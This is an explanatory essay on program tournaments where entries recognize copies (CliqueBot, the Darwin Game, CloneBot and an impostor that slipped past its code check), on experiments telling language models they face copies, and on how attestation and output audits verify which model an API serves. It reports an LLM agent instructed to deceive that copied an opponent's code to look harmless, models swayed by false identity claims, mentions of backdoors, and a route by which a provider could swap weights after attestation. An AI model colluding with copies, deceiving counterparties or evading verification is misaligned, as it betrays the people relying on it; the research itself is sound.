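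Slany and Kienreich submitted more than 10,000 followers, but the organizers accepted only one. They estimated that 10,000 extra followers would have given their leader 10,096,291 points and the Southampton winner 2,117,057. They also entered some programs under an invented name, apparently without the organizers noticing.

Colluding programs are hard to detect from their moves alone. In a 2005 league that allowed one program per team, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two low-scoring programs gave in to the winner after a particular series of moves. They suspected a secret team until they found that both programs also gave in to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which had no arrangement with them. They now think the winner probably had no arrangement either.

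### Small cliques among programs that cooperate anyway

A clique does much worse when its members are rare and other programs can cooperate without recognizing one another. In a 2011 tournament on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, an entry called EvilAlliance opened with five defections and cooperated only with programs that did the same. In the part of the contest where successful programs multiplied, it started with 90 of the 1,980 copies and was extinct by the sixth generation.

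Defecting against outsiders lowered EvilAlliance's score, because many of them were versions of tit for tat, which cooperated with each other and retaliated against it. A CliqueBot among unconditional defectors would not have this disadvantage.

In 2017, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described a closer example, the Darwin Game, which his account places in a college class in 2001. Each entry starts with 100 copies, which play each other in random pairs. Each turn, both players choose a number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each player earns the number it chose in points; otherwise both get nothing. An entry's share of the points becomes its share of the next round's copies.

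Several students agreed to open with 2, 0, 2, cooperate with anyone who did the same, and always play 3 against everyone else. Three members broke the agreement by giving the opening signal but also cooperating with outsiders. After one round, each loyal program had about 98 copies and each of the three traitors had about 130. The loyal programs later died out. Before Mowshowitz published the result, a reader of his *The Darwin Pregame* suspected that someone would win by defecting from the clique.

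A simplified calculation shows why betrayal paid. Suppose loyal members make up a share x of the pool and there are very few traitors. Two cooperating programs take turns playing 2 and 3, so each averages 2.5 per turn. Outsiders refuse to give in to the clique, so games between the two sides pay nothing. Ignoring the opening moves, the average payoffs are:

- loyal member: 2.5x
- outsider: 2.5(1 − x)
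- traitor: 2.5

If x is 0.2, loyal members get 0.5, outsiders get 2 and traitors get 2.5. Loyal members do better than outsiders only when they make up more than half of the pool, and traitors do better than both at any mix.

The result changes if outsiders give in and play 2. A loyal member then earns 3 from each outsider and averages 2.5x + 3(1 − x), which is more than a traitor gets by cooperating with everyone. The actual game was probably between these two cases. Mowshowitz thought about two more loyal members would have let the clique win.

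### Reading source code in 2013

In a 2013 LessWrong tournament, programs could read each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the 21 entries played one round against every other entry. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. The winner defected about 80 percent of the time.

Because chance had a large effect on the results, a participant reran the tournament 100 times with the same entries. The original winner had the third-best average, and the other two medalists ranked sixth and seventh.

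| Entrant | Points in the official run | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 |

Three other entries always cooperated. They scored 24, 26 and 28 in the official run, but the differences came from luck rather than from their code, because all three averaged between 26.0 and 26.2 in the reruns.

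The new leader defected against everyone except those three cooperators. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program simulating it more than once would exceed the ten-second limit and get nothing. The runner-up was designed to mirror its opponents, but in the official run it defected every time. Access to source code did not produce much cooperation among programs whose authors worked separately.

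Exact-copy strategies had almost no chance of succeeding because each person could submit only one program, entrants couldn't copy each other's code, and no program played against itself. A CliqueBot would therefore have defected in all 20 of its games. Before the deadline, one participant warned that without the one-entry rule, the contest would be decided by who could submit the most copies of such a program.

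Some entries did respond to particular words in the opponent's code. One cooperated with selbram's program because its code contained the word "quine". Another recognized itself by looking for its own token, which its author later published so that entrants in any future tournament could copy it.

### CloneBot in the 2020 Darwin Game

The LessWrong user lsusr revived the Darwin Game in 2020 and let programs read each other's code. Under the rules in lsusr's *The Darwin Game* (2020), any program that met a copy of itself also automatically got 2.5 points per turn. Two copies of an entry that always played 2 therefore got 2.5 each per turn, while two different entries that always played 2 would have got only 2 each.

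Another user, Vanilla_cabs, proposed a clique whose members would check each other's code instead of trusting an opening signal. Members would submit a shared template, CloneBot, which recognized other clones and split the points with them by alternating 2 and 3. It became more aggressive against outsiders as the tournament went on.

Complete copies would have left the members tied at the end. The template therefore had a section called the payload, where each member could write their own strategy for use from round 90, after the clones had supposedly eliminated everyone else. To check an opponent, a clone:

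1. split both files into lines
2. compared all the lines before the payload with its own
3. checked that every later line began with at least eight spaces, which was meant to keep a member's own code inside the payload

The clones also used their payloads to decide who would play 3 first, since each could compare the two texts and reach the same answer. Two members hid a second clique in their payloads. Their programs identified each other by lines from the film *The Matrix*, and in round 150 one would play 0 while the other played 5.

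Ten people pledged to join. Eight submitted real clones, one submitted nothing, and one, Multicore, submitted an impostor called EarlyBirdMimicBot. The field had 54 programs, including 21 simple ones that lsusr had written, so the clones made up about 15 percent of it.

Multicore spent more than eight hours looking for a way past the check and found one using an invisible character called the group separator. The Python function that split the files treated this character as the end of a line, but the Python interpreter did not. Starting at a comment partway through the template, Multicore replaced every line break with the group separator. The clones' check still found all the expected lines, but the interpreter treated the rest of the template as part of the comment and ran Multicore's own code from the first round.

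EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with the clones as if it were one of them, but it also cooperated with outsiders. Multicore had persuaded two other people to enter programs that would play 2 for the rest of the game against any opponent that opened with two 2s. EarlyBirdMimicBot could discover this by simulating them and then play 3 every time. Like the Southampton followers, the two programs gave up points to help another entry.

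At least two other members had hoped to cheat. Vanilla_cabs had deliberately left a flaw in an early version of the template to find out who would report it. Of the three or so members who saw that version, only one reported the flaw, and two others later admitted that they had planned to exploit it.

The first published results of *The Darwin Game* came from a faulty game engine, as did a second set. In the first set, the clique held more than half of the pool by round 10. A clone won one of these unofficial runs. In the other, a participant noted that the clones were losing ground, and expected their growing aggression to hurt them more than their opponents unless they reached critical mass.

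lsusr's concluding post on *The Darwin Game* gives the official result. MeasureBot, an entry from outside the clique, led for the first 20 rounds. EarlyBirdMimicBot passed it by round 40 and went on to take over the whole pool. The clones died out before round 90, so their payloads never ran. Second place went to a simple cooperative program that had no test for clique membership.

Simulating an opponent carries a risk that comparing files avoids. According to lsusr's report on the opening rounds of *The Darwin Game*, when another entry ran MeasureBot's code to predict its moves, the code altered that entry so that it would always play 0.

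### How impostors get in

The check split files into lines so that it would ignore harmless differences in how computers mark line endings, and this allowed Multicore to defeat it. A byte-for-byte comparison of the text before the payload would have caught the trick, since a group separator and an ordinary line break are different characters. Requiring the entire file to match would have been stricter still, but it would have ruled out the payloads, which had attracted members who wanted a chance to win.

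Impostors also threaten the green-beard genes that Howard discussed. Rogers and colleagues compare their teams to animals that help their kin, but the green beard is arguably a closer match, because teammates recognize a signal rather than a family tie. Suppose each act of help lowers the giver's fitness by c and raises the receiver's by b. True carriers make up a share g of the population, and mimics, which have the beard but don't help, make up a share m. If animals meet at random, a true carrier gains bg − c(g + m) on average and a mimic gains bg, so mimics always do better and spread. Once g/(g + m) falls below c/b, true carriers do worse than animals with no beard. If c is 1 and b is 3, this happens when fewer than a third of the bearded animals are true carriers.

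### Who decides how many copies there are

These contests suggest that programs that recognize their own kind can score well when they have many partners, as Southampton's did. Recognition also gives competitors a reason to imitate members. Evidence of this includes the three traitors in the 2001 class, and Multicore and the two would-be cheats among the ten people who pledged to join the CloneBots. People who enter such games probably enjoy outwitting each other, so the rate of betrayal may be unusually high.

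The tournaments can't show how often programs meet copies of themselves elsewhere, because the organizers' rules largely determined how often copies met in the tournaments. Southampton could supply half the field in 2004 because entries were unlimited, but the 2013 rules would have prohibited the same approach. Entrants could also influence the number of copies. Slany, who taught 750 computer science students a year, observed that in theory all of them could have been persuaded to enter.

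## Experiments with language models told they face a copy

Tournament organizers decided how often copies could meet, but for agents built on large language models this depends on the uncoordinated choices of users. Many users pick one of the few most capable models, so two agents that trade or negotiate may run on the same one. Researchers have therefore begun telling language models that they face a copy of themselves, or something similar, to see whether they cooperate more.

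Kundu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They stated a similarity score in a sentence of the prompt, and the models had not been built to use one. Earlier theory about similarity scores assumed that players submit policies built for that purpose.

### How nine models responded to a similarity score

Each model played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers instructed it to maximize its own points and told it, as a percentage, how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They varied this percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and sampled each decision ten times.

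When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. The oldest model, GPT-4o, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

| Model | Response as the score rises from 0 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches abruptly from full defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moves gradually from full defection to full cooperation |
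| Qwen 3.5 27B | Moves from full defection to full cooperation |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, then drops back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score and cooperates slightly more as it rises |

The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. With only ten samples, Claude Haiku 4.5's peak of 70 percent has a standard error of up to about 15 points, but its return to zero is harder to explain by chance. The drop disappeared when the prompt named a test as the source of the score.

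Other details of the wording also mattered. An early prompt told the model only how similar it was to its opponent, as a percentage. Some models took this to mean similarity in style or values, while others took it as the chance that their answers were correlated. The final prompt specified similarity in reasoning about the same strategic problem. Even then, some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

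The researchers also used another language model to classify the players' written reasons. Players regularly cited their own gain but rarely the welfare of both players. At high scores, up to 96 percent of the explanations contained the argument Howard examined, that players who reason alike will choose alike.

### When cooperation is stable

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers switching assumes the other player's choice stays fixed. Kundu and colleagues instead assume that the other player makes the same switch with probability b and keeps their original choice with probability 1 − b.

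If both players cooperate, each earns 2. A player who switches to defection expects

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b.

This is at most 2 when b is at least one half, so cooperation is then stable. If both players defect, each earns 1, and a player who switches to cooperation expects 2b, so mutual defection is unstable when b exceeds one half. Setting b to 0 gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives the best outcome the players can reach by all doing the same thing.

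The condition is simpler in terms of G, the amount a cooperator gives the other player. Defecting gains 1 and loses G with probability b, so cooperation is stable if bG ≥ 1, or

b ≥ 1/G.

Kundu and colleagues tested this by raising G from 2 to 5 and then to 9, which lowers the threshold from 50 percent to 20 and then to about 11 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10 and 30 percent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which leaves the threshold unchanged, did not noticeably change the models' choices.

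In the original game, though, the models reached full cooperation somewhat above the predicted 50 percent. Part of the reason may be that a few assumed an opponent that didn't match them would do the opposite of whatever they did. Cooperating then earns 2b and defecting earns 3 − 2b, so cooperating is better only if b is above three quarters. Most assumed such an opponent would defect. Cooperating then still earns 2b but defecting earns 1, so the threshold stays at one half.

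Five of the models also played four other games. In one, each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A player who keeps the point gains 0.5 but loses 0.5 for each of the other two who also keeps theirs, an expected loss of b. The threshold is again one half, but the models had much more difficulty cooperating than in the two-player game. The condition therefore predicts their behavior less well in larger groups.

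A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning at any score, since one player's switch doesn't cause the other's. GPT 5.4 mini often reasoned like a causal decision theorist and treated even a 100 percent similar opponent as a separate decision-maker. The condition fits better with evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, including what a similar player will probably do. Kundu and colleagues offer the condition as a description of how models behave and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would follow it.

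### Scores based on random noise

A high score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other player will choose. To test whether models take this into account, Kundu and colleagues attributed the score to one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality questions, difficult exams and two controls that compared random coin tosses or die rolls.

The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from random sequences. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that such scores were noise, yet when the score was 100 percent, one still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and the other 67 percent. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite a psychology experiment in which participants were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

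The researchers then calculated real scores for pairs of models and had the models play each other. In the table, 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 is the payoff for full cooperation.

| Source of the score | Average payoff when a formula compares answers | Average payoff when the models judge their own similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
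| Problems like Newcomb's | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Very hard exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

In the last row, the models almost always defected with the formula's scores, but cooperated substantially more often with their own ratings, which were much higher. The higher payoff they earned with their own ratings doesn't make those ratings accurate.

### Shared reasoning and shared names

Kundu and colleagues' prompt described similar reasoning without naming a model, so their experiment couldn't test whether models also favor a copy for being a copy. Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the effect of being a copy from that of expecting matching choices in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when they expected the other's choices to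 match their own, so their apparent loyalty to copies came from the expected match.

This matters for behavior-only fairness. If a player would treat a stranger as well as a copy when it expected the same choices from both, it is using identity as evidence of behavior. CliqueBot would still defect against the stranger.

The effect of a name alone is less consistent. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game. Each round, both models received 10 points and could contribute any number of them to a pool. The pool grew by 60 percent, and the two models split it equally. A contributed point therefore returned only 0.8 points to the model that gave it, but if both contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10.

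In some games, the researchers told each model that it was playing "another AI agent". In others, they told it that it was playing itself, by name. This was false, because GPT-4o always faced Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 always faced Qwen3. The table shows how much the false name changed the average contribution when both players had the same instructions.

| Model | Instructed to favor the group, original prompt | Instructed to favor the group, reworded prompt | Instructed to favor itself, original prompt | Instructed to favor itself, reworded prompt |
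|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

With the original prompt, the name made selfish players more generous and group-minded players less generous. Selfish players might have contributed more because they expected a copy to make the same choice, but that expectation gives group-minded players no reason to contribute less.

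Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt, but they had also stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for the model's reasoning. In one of the original games, Claude Sonnet 4 had complained of a "SEVENTH reminder" and taken the repetition as a sign of increasing competition, so the repetition may have caused some of the original effect.

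### Games that copies should play differently

Making the same choice helps players only in games that reward it. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models that the other players ran the same model, then had them play single rounds without communicating. Scores run from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 means that the players did as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

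Most models scored above 0 in games that rewarded matching or contributing to a common good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most scored between 0.2 and 0.65. But in games where the players had to choose different actions, several of the smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5. They tended to pick the same action as their copy.

Suppose two copies must choose different doors out of two, and each picks the left door with probability p. They succeed with probability

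p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is at most one half, when p is one half. If both always choose the same door, they always fail. Being exact copies can't help them beat one half unless something tells them apart, such as a number assigned to each.

Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in games that required different choices. In their discussion, Sinishaw and colleagues assume that the models had no player number to break the tie, but they describe querying the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. The stronger model may have used these labels to choose different actions.

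Every model received the information about the shared model, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the results. Success with one copy also didn't carry over to teams. When teams of two or three copies chose among three actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in most games. The two hosted models, which had done best in pairs, didn't play the team games because of the cost.

### Groups that split by model family

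Companies often combine models from several developers in one system, and each model may see the others' names in messages or prompts. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested how these names affect groups of 9 to 25 agents drawn from up to five open-weight model families in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*.

In one game, the group had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, agents voted one another out until only a few remained. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favoring its own family. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

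The researchers then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes. They measured how closely these clusters matched the family labels on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match:

| What agents saw | Leader election | Voting agents out |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

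When the researchers shuffled the labels, the agents grouped by the false labels instead of by the models they ran on. They also split into groups when the labels were just colors. A visible label was therefore enough to form groups, without any shared code or behavior. Two agents running the same model could end up in different groups, so this favoritism doesn't track program identity.

Because of the splits, groups with visible labels needed on average 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens (the units of text a model generates) to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding family names from the agents but recording them in the software that manages the agents.

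The information given to the models may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Za and colleagues, whose models responded to the other player's expected choices, not its identity. Za and colleagues told models whether the other player would reason as the models did, while Del Giudice and colleagues gave agents almost no information except the labels. Agents with no better reason to prefer one candidate may use a shared label as an easy way to choose.

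A model's provider also helps predict how much it cooperates, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compared 25 models from seven providers. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent. Cooperation also varied between model generations, so an older model's reputation may mislead players who meet its successor.

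### When language models write the programs

Language models can also take part in program games by writing the programs that play. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, write programs for ten matches in a row. Before each match, an agent could read its opponent's previous program. The new programs then played ten rounds of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid.

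Each program received its own source code and its opponent's as inputs, so a CliqueBot would have needed only one line to compare them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't describe any model writing a CliqueBot unprompted, but they didn't count exact-match programs separately, so they might have missed a few.

The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. The agents still adapted to each other, but between matches, by reading the opponent's old program and writing a new one.

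The setup made exact matching difficult because both agents wrote at the same time, so neither could see the text it would need to match. If both had copied the opponent's last program, they would have swapped programs and still not matched.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar code. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately, and the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over ten runs. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat if the code comparison was inconclusive. Tit for tat alone would produce the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence that comparing code sustained cooperation.

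One agent, told to deceive when useful, planned to copy parts of its opponent's program word for word so that its own would look "harmless and familiar". The rest of its program predicted the opponent's next move and exploited it. A check for a partial match, like the CloneBot check that Multicore defeated, can therefore give a false sense of safety.

Models need exact matches less if they can work out what unfamiliar code does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 programs written for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. For 88 percent of the programs, the best model, o4-mini, correctly predicted whether the program would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. Its accuracy was still 84 percent after the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language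 models to interpret an opponent's code, so players can respond to its inferred meaning without a formal proof.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players submit strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. One player at a time decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all, and a language model works out the decision by reading both strategies. Among nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly those players that would share with it. The strategy that always kept everything came last.

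Unlike with CliqueBot, rewording a strategy needn't change the result, but the judge may misread the strategy. Glass also distinguishes strategies that respond to behavior from those that respond to features of the text with no effect on behavior, such as style or a secret keyword. CliqueBot is the second kind. The tournament rules prohibited secret handshakes, so we can't tell from the results how often cliques would have formed without that rule.

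### What the models could not check

When experiments described or named an opponent, the models had to rely on what the researchers told them. Long and Teplica gave false names, Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled labels, and some of Kundu and colleagues' scores measured nothing relevant. The models often responded to this information anyway, so anyone who controls the prompt could exploit them.

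A cautious model would discount such claims. Suppose it believes with probability q that a claimed similarity score of s is genuine, and otherwise expects the opponent to stay put if it switches. The chance that the opponent switches too is then qs, and cooperation in the standard game requires

qs ≥ 1/2.

A model told that it faces an exact copy must consider the claim at least 50 percent likely to be true. If the claim is 80 percent similarity, the minimum rises to 62.5 percent.

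Two agents that run the same model may still differ in quantization, surrounding software or instructions, so a true statement that they share a model doesn't establish that they are copies. To rely on the other being a copy, each agent would need evidence about the other's whole system, including its prompt, which the owner may want to keep secret.

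## How a counterparty can check which model is running

Most customers use a large language model through a provider's API, an interface that accepts text over the internet and returns the model's answer. They can't see the machine or the weights, and *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model name in the API is only a claim. Customers can check it by asking for signed evidence about the files and software on the provider's machine, or by sending the model questions and studying the answers.

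### From weight files to a root hash

Checking a single hash of a weight file means reading the whole file, which can exceed 100 GB. A hash tree lets a computer check one piece at a time. For a file with four blocks, it works like this:

1. Hash each block, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. Join h1 and h2 and hash the result. Do the same with h3 and h4.
3. Join the two new hashes and hash them again. The result is the root hash.

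Changing one bit of block 3 changes h3, the hash above it and the root. To check block 3, a computer needs only that block, h4 and the hash made from h1 and h2. It can recalculate the root from these and compare it with the published one.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models on secure hardware, uses blocks of 4 KB and joins 128 hashes at a time instead of two. A 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks, and four rounds of joining reach the root because 128⁴ is about 268 million. The root is 32 bytes, and the whole tree adds about 0.8 percent to the storage.

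If the weights are public, anyone can download them, rebuild the hash tree and compare root hashes. This works only if everyone packages the files identically, so Tinfoil's tool pins the model version and arranges the folders the same way each time. With private weights, customers can check that the model is the same one as last week, but they still have to trust the developer about which model it is.

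### The attestation sequence

To give customers evidence of what is running on a remote machine, the provider puts the model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory even the operating system can't read. The check then usually goes as follows:

1. As the environment starts, the hardware hashes the code and settings it loads. The result is called a measurement.
2. The client sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
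3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce. The nonce prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's keys and compares the measurement with an allow-list.
5. If both checks succeed, the client encrypts its data so that only the attested environment can read it, and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The provider gets the customer's business only if the measurement matches, which makes this an identity-keyed payoff.

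A measurement taken at launch usually doesn't cover the weights, because the software reads them from disk after the environment has started. A provider could therefore start the approved software, obtain a valid signature and then load a cheaper model without changing the measurement.

Tinfoil's February 2026 design closes this gap by attesting both the root hash and the code that enforces it. The hardware measures the Linux kernel's startup settings, which include the root hash. A part of Linux called dm-verity then checks every block as the software reads it, and the read fails if the block doesn't match the attested root. The signature still covers only the machine's state at startup, but that state includes a rule that stops the machine from reading other weights from that disk. Android phones have protected their system files this way since 2013. In Tinfoil's benchmarks, the checks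 made loading from a fast disk take about 80 percent longer in the worst case, but they didn't slow the model once it was in the graphics processor's memory.

A developer could instead sign the weight files and have the machine check the signature after downloading them. But whoever controls the machine could alter the files after the check and before they are loaded. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes another way to cover weights that load late, in which an open-source server hashes them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. Clients can trust this hash because they can read the server's code and the attestation shows that this code is running.

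### What other designs attest

*Remote Attestation*, a documentation page from the AI company Cohere, describes an encrypted hosting service. A program on the customer's side obtains the evidence and connects only if it matches an approved policy. The program checks evidence from AMD processors itself, while an Intel service checks evidence from Intel processors and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes.

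The evidence covers the firmware, the kernel, the software that runs the model, the policy for its software containers, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The page doesn't list a hash of the weights, so customers can't tell from it whether the attested software contains or checks them. They can still inspect the software, because Cohere publishes the source code and lets outsiders rebuild it to confirm the measurements.

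Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles rather than describing a running service. Here the model's owner also needs protection, because someone else's machine will hold the weights. The attested program is a generic loader that contains no weights and receives them encrypted. A key server releases the decryption key only after checking the loader's attestation, so a modified loader can't get the key it would need to steal the model. Customers can check the same attestation before sending data, but one loader can run many models, so they can't tell from a match which model it has loaded.

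| Design | What the signed evidence covers | Does it identify the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | The startup software, the root hash and the code that enforces it | Yes |
| Cohere | Firmware, kernel, model-running software, container policy, graphics processor firmware and driver | The documentation mentions no weight hash |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | A generic program that loads and runs models | Not by itself |

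All these designs depend on the chip makers' keys, and researchers have already demonstrated attacks on the hardware that protects them.

### What a matching hash leaves open

If the root hash matches in Tinfoil's design, the customer knows that the approved software is running and that it can read only the published weights, but the match doesn't show how the model will behave.

One reason is the sampling settings. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software chooses among them with probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "yes" scores one point higher than "no", and every other token has negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "yes" 73 percent of the time. At 0.5, the same weights answer "yes" 88 percent of the time.

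Other settings can make one model look like another. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested several services that offered Kimi K2.5. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the three services that gave usable answers all looked more like the model's predecessor, Kimi K2, than like Kimi K2.5. A system prompt, text that the provider or customer places before the conversation, can also change the answers. Tools affect what a model can do, so the same weights can send an email in one system and only draft it in another.

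Attestation can cover some of this. In the design of *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the machine hashes the weights at startup, then signs a statement tying the model, the inputs and the system prompt to each output. This covers more of what Kundu and colleagues require for two agents to be exact copies, but it also gives a strict client more reasons to reject a harmless variation.

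Harmless edits can make this check fail, as they do with CliqueBot. If a provider splits one weight file into two, the root changes although every number in the model stays the same, and clients will refuse the model until someone adds the new root to their allow-lists. *Attestable Audits* (2025) offers a partial remedy for quantized models. A trusted environment quantizes the model and signs a statement linking the old hash to the new one. This proves where the new file came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

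A matching hash is also no evidence that the model is safe. If the developer's original file contains a backdoor, meaning harmful behavior that a secret trigger sets off, every exact copy contains it too.

### Inferring the model from its answers

The model APIs of the largest cloud companies offer no attestation of this kind, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), so outsiders usually have to infer which model is running from its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical way to do this. An auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

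Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no". The trusted copy answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and the API 50 percent. The chances that two answers agree are:

- two from the trusted copy: 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58
- two from the API: 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50
- one from each: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50

The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.08. If the distributions were the same, the result would be 0. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. To judge whether a gap is due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the original.

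In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77 percent for changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then applied it to services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit.

Later audits have used other features of the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5, using a classifier to find the closest match in a database of known models. Parikh asked for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet" and compared them with the answers of 94 models. With 40 answers, the method identifies the right model 92.5 percent of the time. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offered each model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and recorded which one it picked.

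| Audit | Services tested | Services that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, from nine companies | 11 (35 percent) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, from three unofficial resellers | 11 (46 percent) |
| Parikh | 96, for 13 open models | 4 (4 percent) |
| Wang and colleagues | 9, for small open models | 2 by tool choice, 8 by the test of Gao and colleagues |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Gao and colleagues test for any difference from Meta's weights, whereas Parikh looks for the nearest known model, so an altered service can still pass Parikh's test. When Parikh compared each service with others offering the same model, 22 of the 96 stood out, but 18 of those were still closest to the model they claimed to offer. Unofficial resellers are also a different market from the established companies in the other audits.

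Test errors alone probably don't explain the resellers' results. On services whose true model Zhang and colleagues knew, the classifier wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest cases and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. If all 24 services had been honest, it would have flagged fewer than one on average. In two cases, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But not every failure suggests a cheaper substitute, since GPT-4o-mini once looked like the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-5-mini once looked like the larger GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues treat such matches as support for a substitution, not proof.

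How much a single failure proves also depends on how common substitution is. With the same error rates, if 4 percent of services substituted another model, the share of failures that were genuine would be

0.04 × 0.95 / (0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.03) = 57 percent.

If half of services did so, it would be 97 percent.

In the clearest of Parikh's four cases, other evidence supported the test's result. A service sold as Llama 4 Maverick answered like Gemma 4, called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and charged for exactly as many input tokens as Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. By October 20, the service had disappeared from OpenRouter, the marketplace where Parikh found it. Another case is consistent with the claimed model running with its reasoning turned off, and the other two remain unresolved.

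The model behind a name can also change over time. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. Their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also needs an API that returns these probabilities, and only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

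### Why the two kinds of check disagree

An output test checks the distribution of a model's answers to chosen prompts, because the auditor never sees the model file. It satisfies behavior-only fairness, as does a similarity score based only on outputs, but a hash check does not. However, the answers also depend on everything in the system besides the model.

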